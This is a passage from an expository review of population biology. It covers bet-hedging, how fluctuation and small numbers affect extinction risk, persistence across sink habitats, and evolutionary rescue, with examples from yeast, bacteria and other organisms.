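where N is the cap, μ is the strategy's growth rate, r is its extinction rate and c is the rate at which mutants with other strategies take over. A difference of 0.01 in growth rate makes a strategy 2.7 times as common when N is 100, and 22,000 times as common when N is 1,000. Extinction has a weaker influence as N grows. To kill a larger population, a harsh spell must last longer, and long spells are exponentially rare, so the extinction rate falls as a power of N. Once r is well below c, mutants replace a strategy long before extinction would, and extra safety makes almost no difference.

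This calculation depends on how the simulation treats extinction. Whenever a population died out, the researchers started a new one and counted both in the same long record. Safe strategies appear more often in that record partly because the populations that use them last longer. Within a living population, a mutant still spreads mainly by growing faster. Evolution in the model favours safety only because a new population always replaces a dead one.

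The growth curve is flat at its peak, so a small step away from the growth optimum reduces growth very little but can noticeably lower the extinction rate. Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues note that earlier work found strategies of this kind, which greatly reduce fluctuations with almost no loss of average growth.

### Hedging against chance deaths

In all the cases so far, the danger comes from conditions that many cells share. Bad luck that strikes individuals independently matters little to a large population, as with the mothers and their nests. But *Bet-hedging against Demographic Fluctuations* (Xue and Leibler, 2017) shows that hedging against it can be beneficial when new colonies start from a single individual, even if the environment never changes.

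A founder's line can die out by chance even if births are more common than deaths. Let q be the probability of this, β the birth rate and δ the death rate. The first event is either the founder's death, with probability δ/(β + δ), or a birth, after which both lines must die out, with probability q². So

q = δ/(β + δ) + q²β/(β + δ),

and the solution below 1 is q = δ/β. Growth depends on the difference β − δ, and extinction on the ratio, so one type can be better at growing and another at surviving. In Xue and Leibler's example, the fast type has a birth rate of 2 and a death rate of 1. Its growth rate is 1, but half of its founders fail. The other type has a birth rate of 0.5 and a death rate of 0.1. It grows at only 0.4, but just a fifth of its founders fail.

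In the model, individuals live in patches of up to 100 and sometimes move to empty ones. If they move very often, the patches behave as one large population and the fast type spreads best. If they move very rarely, most patches are full and the species spreads only as quickly as new colonies take hold. The better-surviving type then spreads about 60% faster, because 80% of its founders succeed, compared with 50% of the fast type's. At intermediate rates of movement, a species does best by producing both types.

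Xue and Leibler added hostile periods that struck each patch independently, and found that hedging against these periods and hedging against chance deaths are two forms of the same strategy. They measure success throughout by how fast the whole species expands. A failed colony counts as a lost opportunity, because others remain.

### Small numbers and the geometric mean

Small population size can also make bet-hedging harmful when the geometric mean predicts that it should spread. The usual rule is that a hedger spreads whenever its geometric mean growth is higher than its rival's. *Beyond the (geometric) mean* (Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich, 2024) reports simulations that added chance to the environment, to reproduction and to the share of each type produced. In these simulations, bet-hedging could be harmful in small populations and beneficial in larger ones. The reversal occurred for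 both conservative and diversified hedgers. It also occurred with published data on the poppy *Papaver dubium*, whose seeds sprout at varying times, and on *Salmonella typhimurium*, which makes persisters. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* summarises the result as a reversal at a population of about 100 when the geometric means differ by about 0.01.

This result differs from that of Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues, who found that small populations evolve safer strategies, because the two studies measure different things. Weissman and colleagues ask whether a hedging type that appears in a population will replace the type already there. In a small population, one type takes over by chance within a few generations, often before a bad spell in which hedging would help. The hedger then has lower average growth and gets little of the benefit. Mendívil-Carboni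 and colleagues also count what happens to the population after one type has taken over, when the safer strategy helps it last longer.

Libby and Ratcliff found a case in which competition within a population leads to its extinction. They simulated 1,000 cells of two types that differed only in which disasters killed them. Each round had a 10% chance of a disaster that removed every cell of one type. Lineages whose cells switched type at 10% of births survived 100,000 rounds in more than 99% of runs, while those that switched at 2.5% of births or fewer always died out. But when disasters tended to hit the same type many times in a row, and both kinds of lineage competed in one population, the slow switchers won because they lost fewer offspring by producing fewer of the type that kept dying. When a disaster then hit the other type, too few cells of the spared type were left, if any, for the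 population to survive.

Averages also omit how offspring are divided among parents. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* gives the example of five individuals that leave six offspring, a growth factor of 1.2. If one parent has two offspring and the others have one each, a lone individual reproducing in this pattern always leaves at least one descendant. If one parent has all six, a lone individual has an 80% chance of leaving none. A geometric mean calculated from population totals is the same in both cases.

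### Many lineages or only one

Natural selection can favour a strategy that gives each lineage a poor chance of surviving. Suppose there are many separate lineages of two types. The safe type never dies out. The fast type grows 1% more per generation, but each of its lineages has an independent 0.5% chance per generation of being destroyed. The fast type's total therefore grows about 0.5% more per generation than the safe type's. After a thousand generations it is about 140 times as large, although only about one in 150 of the fast type's original lineages still exists.

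Selection depends on the total number of descendants across all lineages, and the few lineages that survive the fast strategy have grown enough to make up for all the ones that died. The strategy therefore looks successful to an observer who sees only the survivors. A single lineage that follows it, with no others to replace it, has a 99.3% chance of extinction. The ruin formula from the first section describes that risk, which depends on fluctuation as well as drift.

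Separation allows many lineages to take risks that one lineage could not. When Libby and Ratcliff divided their cells into subpopulations that met disasters independently and exchanged migrants, the risk of extinction fell, and slow switchers could persist. Migrants from surviving groups could refill empty ones. A disaster that hit every group at once, as a hurricane can hit neighbouring islands, would remove that protection.

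*A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty* studies how larvae of the roundworm *C. elegans* choose between two paths of development. According to the paper, individuals with independent luck should each maximise their average contribution to later generations, even at some risk of death, but in the extreme case where all of them share exactly the same luck, no possible gain justifies a choice that could wipe out the whole population.

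That rule is too strict to apply literally, because most real populations face some risk of extinction whatever they do. Growth can also reduce that risk, since a larger population takes longer to wipe out. A lone lineage therefore has a reason to grow, but only while the added size lowers its risk more than the way it grows raises it. In the model of Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues, which caps the population at 100, the safest strategy was to produce almost no fast cells.

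## Populations that shrink on average

A population whose geometric mean growth is below 1 will eventually die out. Among such populations, the ones that fluctuate more can last longer. Takuya Okabe, Jin Yoshimura and Hiromu Ito simulated three such populations in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*. Each population started with 100 individuals, and good and bad generations were equally likely. Whether a generation was good or bad set the average number of offspring for everyone, and each individual's number varied randomly around that average.

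| Population | Bad generation | Good generation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Variable | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Volatile | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.775 |

The researchers ran each case 10,000 times. After about 15 generations, more of the volatile populations were still alive than of the other two.

Multiplying the growth factors together, ignoring individual luck, shows why. Even 30 good generations in a row would cut the steady population from 100 to 0.12 of an individual, so it has almost no chance of lasting that long. The volatile population still has at least one individual after 30 generations if at least 19 of those generations were good, which happens about 10% of the time. The variable population still has at least one about 2% of the time.

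After ten generations, the volatile population has already fallen below one individual in about 5% of histories, whereas the steady population can't have fallen below five. In the random-walk model, all three populations take about 18 generations on average to fall from 100 to one, a drop of 4.6 log units, because each loses an average of 0.255 log units per generation. Fluctuation makes some extinctions earlier and others later, without changing the average time much. The steady population is therefore more likely to survive to generation 10, but the volatile one is more likely to survive to generation 30. In nature, a later extinction may also give a population time to adapt.

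### Which average stays fixed

The volatile population also has more offspring on average, 0.85 per individual against 0.775. When the bad generation gets worse, the good generation must improve by a larger amount to keep the geometric mean the same. In the table, the volatile population's bad factor is 0.25 lower than the steady population's, and its good factor is 0.40 higher.

A fairer test of fluctuation alone is to compare the volatile population with one that multiplies by 0.85 every generation. The steady population takes about 28 generations to fall from 100 to one, ten more than the volatile population takes on average. Fluctuating between 0.5 and 1.2 therefore looks harmful compared with a steady 0.85, though it looks helpful compared with a steady 0.775.

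Okabe and his colleagues also ran this kind of test, holding the arithmetic mean at 1.005 and the good factor at 1.29 while varying how often good generations came. To keep the mean at 1.005, they had to make the bad generations worse as good ones became more common. If half the generations are good, for instance, the bad factor is 0.72 and the geometric mean is 0.964. Survival fell steadily as good generations became more common, and once they made up more than half, nearly every population died out. The average size over all the runs still grew because a handful of populations escaped extinction. When they instead held the geometric mean at 0.95 and the bad factor at 0.8, survival to generation 100 rose with the size of the good factor.

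Both results follow from the first section's approximation, in which variance lowers the geometric mean unless a higher arithmetic mean makes up for it. Most real choices fit neither comparison exactly, so the useful question is how much a riskier strategy raises average growth.

### Drift divided by fluctuation

Okabe and Yoshimura (2022), in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, proposed a single number for comparing strategies, the drift divided by the fluctuation. Suppose a population starts x log units above the floor, with drift m and fluctuation s. After t generations its distance above the floor is roughly normally distributed, with mean x + mt and standard deviation s√t. The chance that it lies below the floor is therefore the share of a standard normal distribution below

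−(x + mt)/(s√t).

When t is large, x matters little and the expression is close to −(m/s)√t. The strategy with the highest m/s then has the best chance of being above the floor.

The ratio is −7.9 for the steady population, −1.0 for the variable one and −0.58 for the volatile one, and long-run survival improves in the same order. The ratio also explains why more fluctuation can help or hurt survival when the drift is fixed. A larger s brings the ratio closer to zero, which is an improvement if the drift is negative and a loss if it is positive.

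Which type has more survivors can depend on the number of generations. Okabe and his colleagues returned to the dry-year and wet-year plants, but used scores close to those in the first section as actual growth factors, so that every type shrinks. A type that makes the two kinds of plant in equal numbers has factors of 0.80 and 0.79, and a geometric mean of 0.795. The specialist with the higher arithmetic mean has factors of 0.6 and 1.0, and a geometric mean of 0.775. The mixed type had more survivors up to about generation 30, but this specialist had more after generation 40. The researchers needed a million runs to see this, because at most about one population in a hundred lasts 40 generations. For as long as most populations were alive, the type with the higher geometric mean had more survivors.

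The ratio has its own weaknesses, mainly for populations that grow. It does not depend on how close a population starts to the floor, and it counts a population that fell below the floor and came back as a survivor. If one population of 1,000 has a drift of 0.02 and a fluctuation of 0.2, and another has both figures doubled, their ratios are equal. But by the ruin formula, the first has a 0.1% chance of ever dying out and the second about 3%. Okabe and Yoshimura also apply the ratio to a gambler who wins an even-money bet 60% of the time. By that measure the best choice is never to bet, which suits someone who cares only about not losing money but not anyone who needs to grow.

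### Two habitats that each lose the population

Ecologists call a habitat a sink if a population would die out if it lived only there. In 1998 Vincent Jansen and Jin Yoshimura showed that a population can persist by spreading over two sinks. Okabe and Yoshimura give an example based on the cabbage butterfly. Some plants are good places for eggs, but in one generation in three, grazing animals such as cows destroy nearly everything there. The growth factor on these plants is 5 in a good generation and 0.005 in a bad one. Other plants are safe but poor, with a factor of 0.7 every time. Each female lays a fixed share of her eggs on the grazed plants and the rest on the safe ones.

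| Eggs on grazed plants | Bad generation | Good generation | Arithmetic mean | Fluctuation | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 2.46 | 1.78 | 0.84 | 1.36 |
| 62% | 0.27 | 3.37 | 2.33 | 1.19 | 1.45 |
| 100% | 0.005 | 5.00 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 0.50 |

The butterflies die out if they lay their eggs on only one kind of plant, but a population that lays 62% of its eggs on the grazed plants grows by 45% a generation. The ratio of drift to fluctuation is highest at a more cautious 41%.

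The 62% split produces fewer offspring on average than laying every egg on the grazed plants, but it cuts the fluctuation by nearly two thirds, so the whole gain comes from less fluctuation. Compared with using only the safe plants, the split raises both the average and the fluctuation. The gain there comes from the higher average, and the added fluctuation reduces it. Without fluctuation, an arithmetic mean of 2.33 would give growth of 2.33 instead of 1.45.

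Two identical habitats make a cleaner test, because moving between them can't change the average. Suppose each has a growth factor of 1.8 or 0.5 with equal probability, and the population divides itself evenly between them every generation. Each habitat alone has an arithmetic mean of 1.15 and a geometric mean of 0.949, so a population confined to it dies out. If the two habitats vary independently, the factor for the whole population is 1.8 a quarter of the time, 1.15 half the time and 0.5 a quarter of the time. The arithmetic mean is still 1.15, but the smaller fluctuations raise the geometric mean to 1.045, so the population grows.

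The population's gain depends on the correlation between the habitats. If the habitats always have good and bad generations together, the geometric mean is 0.949 again. If one is always good when the other is bad, the population grows by 15% every generation. In this example, the population persists only if the correlation is below about 0.45.

Evans, Ralph and colleagues (2011), in *Stochastic population growth in spatially heterogeneous environments*, proved a general version for populations that move continuously among habitats with random conditions. Long-run growth equals the average growth rate across habitats, weighted by the share of the population in each, minus half the variance of the whole population's growth. Movement can therefore help by putting more individuals in better habitats or by lowering that variance. *Stochastic population growth in spatially heterogeneous environments: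 the density-dependent case* adds crowding and shows that when two habitats receive identical shocks, movement adds to one habitat's growth exactly what it takes from the other's, so it cannot sustain a population in two sinks.

### Habitats that take turns

Good conditions often come in runs, and a population can benefit from a run if some of its members are in the right place when it starts. In *When can a population spreading across sink habitats persist?*, Benaim, Lobry and colleagues (2023) studied habitats whose growth rates rise and fall in a regular cycle. They found that some combination of cycle length and movement lets the population grow if and only if the highest growth rate among the habitats at each moment, averaged over the cycle, is positive.

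One half of the proof shows that the total never grows faster than a population that always lived in the best habitat. Movement only shifts individuals between habitats, so the total grows at an average of the local rates, weighted by where the individuals are. That average can't exceed the largest of the rates.

Suppose two habitats alternate between growth rates of +1 and −1.5 and are always in opposite states. Each averages −0.25, so each is a sink. But one habitat is always at +1, so the population can grow if the spells are long and individuals move between habitats at a moderate rate. If they move too rarely, hardly any are in a habitat when it turns good. If they move so often that they split each spell evenly between the two, the population's growth rate is −0.25.

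Local fluctuation is essential here, because if both habitats had a constant rate of −0.25, the population would die out however it moved. As in the simulations of shrinking populations, the comparison holds the drift in each habitat fixed, but a habitat that swings between +1 and −1.5 has brief periods of growth. Movement lets the population benefit from this growth without taking the full loss afterwards.

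Moving slows a population's growth when good places stay good. Evans and colleagues cite *Mimosa pigra*, a woody weed that invaded wetlands in tropical Australia. It doubled every 1.2 years on favourable patches but took 6.7 years to double across the region, because many of its seeds landed in unsuitable savanna between the wetlands.

In an experiment published in 2007, Matthews and Gonzalez varied the temperature of linked and unlinked laboratory populations of *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled organism. Evans and colleagues report that when temperatures varied independently between habitats, all the linked populations lasted until the end of the experiment, while some of the unlinked ones died out. Linked populations also grew faster when similar temperatures tended to follow one another. *The inflationary effects of environmental fluctuations ensure the persistence of sink meta-populations*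 reports that *Paramecium* living only in sinks persisted for many generations. These results don't show that the linked populations would last indefinitely, but the extinction of some unlinked ones shows that the danger was real. Linked populations tend to be steadier together than singly, and Kortessis, Glass and colleagues (2025), in *Metapopulations, the inflationary effect, and consequences for public health*, attribute much of this tendency to the same interplay of movement and changing conditions.

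### When a weaker mutant gains from gambling

In all these cases the population itself can die out. Calvo, Muñoz and Galla (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, instead studied whether a single mutant can take over a population of fixed size. Residents earn a payoff of zero in both environments, while mutants earn more than zero in one and less in the other. At each step the model picks two individuals at random, and if their types differ, one replaces the other. With the strength of selection set to 1, the mutant replaces the resident with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the mutant's payoff advantage. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage takes over a population of 100 in 1% of cases.

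A mutant that always earns −1 has practically no chance of taking over. A mutant that earns +5 in one environment and −7 in another, equally common one also averages −1, but its chance depends on how fast the environment changes. If the environment changes at every step, the paper's formulas give the mutant about a 0.5% chance. If the environment changes so slowly that it stays the same throughout the takeover, the chance is nearly 50%, since the mutant almost always wins if it appears in the good environment. In simulations where the environment changed about once every ten generations, the mutant went through booms and busts, and a long enough boom completed the takeover.

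Rare good environments can also reward this gamble, but only when change is slow. A mutant that earns +5 a quarter of the time and −3 otherwise again averages −1, and has about a 25% chance of winning if the environment doesn't change. When change is fast, the good environment must be common. A mutant that earns +1 three quarters of the time and −10 otherwise averages −1.75, yet wins 55% of its contests, because the −10 payoff can do little more than make it lose every contest in the bad quarter. With the signs reversed, the mutant averages +1.75 but loses 55% of its contests.

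When Calvo and colleagues measure the average in reproductive success instead of payoffs, variance neither helps nor harms under fast change. The gain under fast change therefore comes from measuring the average in payoffs. Under slow change, variance can still help a mutant that does worse than the residents on average, much as a risky bet can help a gambler who is behind and needs a large sum by a deadline. A mutant that already does better than the residents on average can instead improve its chances by giving up some average success for steadier results.

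Stretching growth factors further from a fixed arithmetic mean always lowers their geometric mean. In an appendix, Calvo and colleagues suggest that more variance might also raise the geometric mean if rare outcomes are very good, but this is an artefact of cutting off the series for the logarithm after its third term. For example, a factor of 0.9 with probability 0.9 and 1.9 with probability 0.1 gives an arithmetic mean of 1 and a geometric mean of 0.97. Stretching the factors to 0.8 and 2.8 with the same probabilities keeps the arithmetic mean at 1 but lowers the geometric mean to 0.91.

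In the takeover model, the population as a whole also cannot go extinct. When a mutant's line dies in a bad spell, residents fill its places and the population stays at 100. Many mutants can fail for each one that succeeds without shrinking the population. A population made up entirely of such mutants would have no residents to replace the lines that die.

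## Evolutionary rescue of populations facing lethal conditions

A shrinking population can escape extinction if some of its members carry a heritable variant that lets them multiply in conditions that kill the others. Biologists call this recovery through genetic adaptation evolutionary rescue. Conservationists hope for it, while doctors and farmers try to prevent it, because for them it means resistance to drugs and pesticides. Uecker, Osmond and colleagues write in *Modeling evolutionary rescue* that rescue is too likely in medicine and agriculture and seems too unlikely in conservation.

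Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt coined the term "evolutionary rescue" in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995). They described how, when conditions suddenly worsen, a population shrinks while selection raises its average growth factor. If that factor gets back above 1 in time, population size follows a U-shaped curve. Gomulkiewicz and Holt also set a critical size, below which bad luck for a few individuals would probably wipe out the population, and compared the time the population takes to fall to that size with the time it takes to adapt.

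### Decline against adaptation

*Environmental fluctuations can promote evolutionary rescue in high-extinction-risk scenarios* (Peniston, Barfield and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of this model in which many genes influence a trait such as heat tolerance. An individual is less likely to survive the further its trait is from the best value for the conditions. Each generation, selection closes a fixed share of the gap between the population's average and the best value. That share is larger when more of the variation among individuals is genetic.

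In their main example, selection closes 4.5% of the gap between the population's average trait value and the best value each generation, and a perfectly adapted population grows by 14% per generation. The population starts at 10,000 individuals and has a critical size of 100. If the best value jumps by 3.8 standard deviations of the trait, the growth factor drops to 0.59, and the population shrinks for 17 generations to about 280 before it recovers. If the jump is 13% larger, at 4.3 standard deviations, the growth factor drops to 0.49. The population then falls below 100 in the 12th generation, about eight generations before it would have begun to grow again, and goes extinct.

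That conclusion depends on where the critical size is set. Population size in this model can take any value, so without a critical size the second population would fall to about 50 and then recover too.

### Counting the mutants

Resistance to a poison often depends on a single gene, which allows a simpler calculation with no critical population size. In *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, Orr and Unckless (2008) start with a population of N individuals that shrinks by a fraction r each generation. The population sizes N, N(1 − r), N(1 − r)² and so on add up to N/r. If each individual has a chance u of carrying a new mutation that lets its carriers increase in number under the new conditions, about Nu/r such mutants will appear before the population dies out.

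Most mutant lines still disappear by chance while they have only a few members. Let e be the chance that a line establishes itself. The expected number of rescuing lines is then

N × u × e / r.

When successes are rare and independent, the chance of having none is the exponential of minus the expected number. The chance of rescue is therefore

1 − exp(−N × u × e / r).

The table uses a mutation rate of one in ten million and an establishment chance of 0.1.

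| Starting size | Decline per generation | Mutants expected | Rescuing lines expected | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1 million | 50% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 million | 10% | 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10% | 100 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The establishment chance follows from the mutant's growth, by the same reasoning as for the founders of microbe colonies. If the number of offspring varies randomly (as a Poisson variable) around an average of 1 + g, then

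1 − e = exp(−(1 + g)e),

and for small g the solution is close to e = 2g. A mutant that grows by 5% a generation therefore has roughly a 10% chance of establishing itself.

When the decline in the table steepens from 10% to 50%, e stays the same, which assumes that harsher conditions don't hurt the mutant. In Orr and Unckless's version, the mutant has a fixed advantage over the rest of the population, so a harsher environment leaves fewer chances for mutants to arise and makes each of them grow more slowly. But Uecker and colleagues note that a faster decline removes competitors, which can help a mutant spread. They conclude that it is unclear in general whether a stronger stress makes rescue more or less likely.

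A population of a million that shrinks by 10% a generation lasts for about 130 generations, but half of its chance of rescue comes from mutants that arise in the first seven. Mutants arise in proportion to population size, which is highest at the start. In Orr and Unckless's simulations, crowding lowered the chance of rescue because most of the useful mutants appeared early, when crowding still slowed their growth.

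### Variants already in the population

A population may also contain the useful variant before conditions change. The population in the second row of the table can expect one new mutant during its whole decline. If ten individuals already carried the variant, the chance of rescue would rise from 10% to 67%. Orr and Unckless calculate that about 3/e carriers, or 30 in this example, give a 95% chance of rescue.

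The number of carriers depends on the variant's effect before the change. Orr and Unckless give figures for a population of 10,000, a mutation rate of one in a million and a variant with a 3% advantage in the new conditions.

| Where the variant comes from | Rescue if the population declines 1% a generation | Rescue if it declines 2% |
|---|---|---|
| New mutation after the change | 3.9% | 1.0% |
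| Already present, formerly harmful (cost of 1%) | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Already present, formerly neutral | 10.5% | 9.3% |

Neutral variants are the most likely to rescue a population because selection didn't keep them rare. At the back-mutation rate Orr and Unckless assume, a population of 10,000 contains about 100 copies of the neutral variant on average. If every population had exactly 100, rescue would be almost certain at the slower rate of decline. But most populations have no copies, and a few have many. The extra copies in those few add little to the overall chance of rescue, since a population can't be rescued more than once.

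*The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) gives a rule for whether rescue is more likely to come from variants already present or from new mutations. Variants already present are the more likely source if their starting frequency is above u/r, the number of new mutants per original individual. If selection against a harmful variant had balanced new mutations to it, this condition is met when the variant's former fitness disadvantage was smaller than the population's present rate of decline.

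Larger populations are usually safer, but *Surviving environmental change* describes an exception in which the rescuing variant was slightly harmful before the change. In a very small population, chance outweighs selection against the variant, so it may have spread to every member before the change. A medium-sized population is large enough for selection to keep the variant rare but may be too small to contain any copies of it. Extinction risk can therefore rise with population size before it falls.

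### Yeast in salt and bacteria in antibiotics

Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez, biologists at McGill University, tested how population size affects rescue in 2009. They moved hundreds of populations of baker's yeast into normally lethal concentrations of salt. Some recovered within 25 generations, but those below a clear threshold size did not. The formula has a similar threshold, since the chance of rescue rises from 1% to 63% when the population is 100 times larger.

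Bell (2017) explains in the review *Evolutionary Rescue* that rescue in these yeast populations came from rare resistant cells present from the start. In a later experiment, Bell's group started each population from a single clone, so that only new mutations could help, and raised the salt in steps. Larger populations again adapted better, producing more mutations and also mutations with larger effects.

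Bacteria gave a similar result. Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) report in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* that 25 of 48 large populations survived the antibiotic streptomycin, against 3 of 47 small ones. The formula implies that the large populations had about eleven times as many rescuing lines on average. Populations founded from a mixture of clones also evolved resistance more often than those founded from a single clone.

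In 2011 Bell and Gonzalez published a much larger yeast experiment. According to McGill University's *Evolution to the rescue* (2011), a robot tracked more than 2,000 populations over several months, and rescue took 50 to 100 generations. Each plate had a salt gradient across its small wells, so the yeast could extend its range by adapting at the edge. On some plates the researchers moved 5% of the cells between wells in each growth cycle. Bell reports that rescue was about twice as frequent on these plates as on those with isolated wells. Slower increases in salt also helped.

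Movement helps because a resistant line can leave the well where it arose. Without movement, dividing a species into isolated groups doesn't change the chance that it survives somewhere. A hundred separate populations of a million each have the same chance of producing at least one rescuing line as a single population of 100 million, but on average about 90 of the hundred would die out. Similarly, Bell notes that two competing species facing the same stress have the same combined chance of producing a resistant variant as one species with their total numbers, but the variant may arise in only one of them, and the other then goes extinct.

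### The speed of change

In 2013, Haley Lindsey, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues at the University of Washington directly tested whether the speed at which a drug dose rises affects survival, using 1,255 populations of *E. coli* and the antibiotic rifampicin. Macmillan's textbook exercise *Apply What You've Learned* describes the design. Every population ended at the same concentration of the drug. The researchers gave 801 populations the full dose immediately after the first transfer to fresh medium. The dose rose to that level by the middle of the experiment for another 270, and only at the end for the remaining 184.

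Bell reports that most of the populations given a slowly rising dose survived, while very few of those given the full dose at once did. The middle group's survival rate was between the two. Populations given a slowly rising dose also spent much less time at the highest concentration, which could explain some of the difference.

Genetic evidence more strongly suggests that speed itself mattered. The few survivors of the sudden dose had single mutations in a gene for the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, while survivors of the slow rise usually had two or more mutations. The researchers put these mutations into bacteria one at a time and found that some protected only against low doses. These weak mutations let a population survive moderate doses long enough to acquire another mutation that protected against high ones. In the University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species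 from almost certain extinction* (2013), Kerr explains that a population that meets the high dose abruptly can't take this two-step path.

A rough calculation shows how much the order matters. Take the million cells from the table, and suppose that only a cell with two particular mutations can survive the full dose. If the dose comes at once, on average one cell has the first mutation, and that cell and its descendants total about ten cells before they die out. Each has a one-in-ten-million chance of gaining the second mutation, and a double mutant has a 10% chance of establishing itself, so the chance of rescue is about one in ten million. If the dose rises slowly enough for the population to stay at a million, a first mutation that establishes itself appears after about 100 generations on average, and a second about 100 generations after the first has spread.

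Doctors use the same principle when they treat an infection with several drugs together, because a microbe then needs several mutations at once to survive. Uecker and colleagues credit this approach with success against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, but say it isn't clear that combinations always work better than a single drug.

Slow change also helps when many genes affect a trait. In the example from Peniston and colleagues, the population dies out if the best trait value jumps by 4.3 standard deviations. If the same shift happened at 0.07 standard deviations a generation, over about 60 generations, the population would lag behind but never shrink. It could follow a change of up to about 0.08 standard deviations a generation indefinitely. Bell cites a more general estimate of about 0.1 from Reinhard Bürger and Michael Lynch, and adds that the limit may be much lower for very small populations.

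Earlier exposure doesn't always help. Gonzalez and Bell kept two species of yeast in a range of salt concentrations for eight growth cycles and then moved them to a lethal one. Rescue was more frequent in baker's yeast that had lived in high but survivable salt. Its wild relative, which tolerates much less salt, did not benefit.

### When genetic variety costs growth

Trait variation slows the growth of a population that is already well adapted, because individuals far from the best trait value survive less well. In Peniston and colleagues' example, half of this variation is genetic, and that half lowers the growth of a perfectly adapted population by 2.3% a generation. If conditions never changed, the population would grow faster without it.

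A population with no genetic variation could not adapt to a jump of 3.8 standard deviations. It would shrink by 41% every generation and fall below the critical size of 100 in the ninth. With the genetic variation, it recovers. The amount of genetic variation also limits how fast a population can follow a steady change. Halving it lowers the fastest change the population can follow from 0.08 to 0.04 standard deviations a generation.

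Lande and Shannon examined this trade-off in 1996 and concluded that genetic variation lowers growth when conditions are constant or vary unpredictably, and raises it when the changes are large and predictable enough for evolution to follow. In the same model, if the best trait value in each generation is unrelated to the last, selection pulls the population towards a value that is already out of date. The average squared gap between the population and the best value is then about 2% larger than if the population hadn't evolved. Evolving reduces the gap only if the correlation between successive generations' best values is above about a third, and at a correlation of 0.9 it reduces the squared gap by 27%.

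Reducing the gap isn't enough, because the population still bears the 2.3% loss. At a correlation of 0.9, the variation is a net benefit only if the best value fluctuates with a standard deviation more than about 1.3 times that of the trait. Preserving genetic variety in a threatened species therefore has a small regular drawback and a large benefit if conditions shift. The benefit is much greater for a lasting shift than for brief disturbances. The reverse is true of dormancy in bet-hedging seeds, which helps against bad years that pass.

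### Runs of good years

Fluctuations in the environment usually make rescue less likely, but Peniston and colleagues found that they can help populations that would otherwise almost certainly die out. They ran each version of their model 1,000 times for 1,000 generations. After a small jump in the best trait value, populations in steady conditions always recovered, but fluctuations drove some extinct through runs of bad years. After a large jump, populations in steady conditions always died out, but fluctuations gave some a run of good years that slowed their decline and gave them time to adapt.

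The good years have to come early. In the harsh case, average conditions over the first 20 generations predicted with 96% accuracy whether a population survived. Conditions in generations 41 to 60 predicted survival with 80% accuracy, which is no better than always guessing extinction, since 80% of the populations died out. The benefit also depended on good years coming in runs. In simulations that tracked whole individuals, fluctuations without runs gave no benefit.

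A second model, in which rescue needs a single new mutation, shows where the benefit comes from. Peniston and colleagues held the geometric mean of the birth rate fixed while they increased its fluctuation, which raises the arithmetic mean, as with the shrinking populations in the previous section. If non-mutants have a geometric mean growth of 0.8 and their log growth has a standard deviation of 0.5, their arithmetic mean growth is 0.91. Compared with constant growth of 0.8, the average number of births before extinction more than doubles, and so does the average number of mutants. Fluctuation slightly lowers each mutant line's chance of survival, but the increase in mutants usually outweighs this.

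Whether the extra mutants help depends on how many would arise without fluctuation. In steady conditions, the model population starts with 100 individuals and produces about 2,000 births before it dies out. At a mutation rate of one in 100,000, those births produce an average of 0.02 mutants, and fluctuation raises the population's chance of survival. At a rate of one in 100, they produce an average of 20, and fluctuation lowers the chance. Rescue is then nearly certain in an average decline, and the main danger is an early run of bad years that kills the population before many mutants appear.

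Here too, the benefit of fluctuation depends on which average stays fixed. If the arithmetic mean stayed fixed and the years were independent, fluctuation would add no mutants on average, but their number would vary more from one possible history to another.

Other studies disagree about the effects of fluctuation, partly because they compare different things. *Evolutionary rescue in a fluctuating environment* finds that irregular switching between good and harsh conditions speeds up extinction and hinders rescue, compared with regular switching. *The double-edged effect of environmental fluctuations on evolutionary rescue* combines simulations with experiments on a green alga in increasingly salty water. Large fluctuations eventually caused extinction in the simulations, but in the laboratory, strains that had lived through large fluctuations could grow in a harsh environment where other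 strains couldn't.

Peniston and colleagues say that fluctuation matters much less than the size of the population and the size of the environmental change. They offer their advice to conservation managers as hypotheses. If a population is in great danger, managers should act as soon as possible after the change, which would imitate an early run of good years. If it will probably recover, they should spread their funds over time to keep conditions stable. Peniston and colleagues also doubt that fluctuation would help against steady, gradual change, which has no critical early period.

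### Where rescue fails

Rescue is well documented in pests and microbes. Bell reports that the number of insect species resistant to insecticides rose from a few in the mid-1940s to about 500 by the mid-1980s. Antibiotic resistance is widespread and vaccine resistance is absent, which he attributes mainly to the size of the pathogen population. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks invaders while they are very rare, whereas doctors prescribe antibiotics once the bacteria are abundant.

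Evolutionary rescue has a worse record in larger organisms. In Hawaii, a parasitic fly locates male crickets by their song, and many males evolved silent wings within 20 generations. But chestnut trees lost populations throughout their range to an introduced fungus and showed no sign of evolving resistance, which Bell attributes to their long generations. Eight of 12 studies of how land plants respond to climate change estimated that adaptation was too slow to keep up. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, a review from January 2025, finds that direct evidence of rescue in natural populations is limited.

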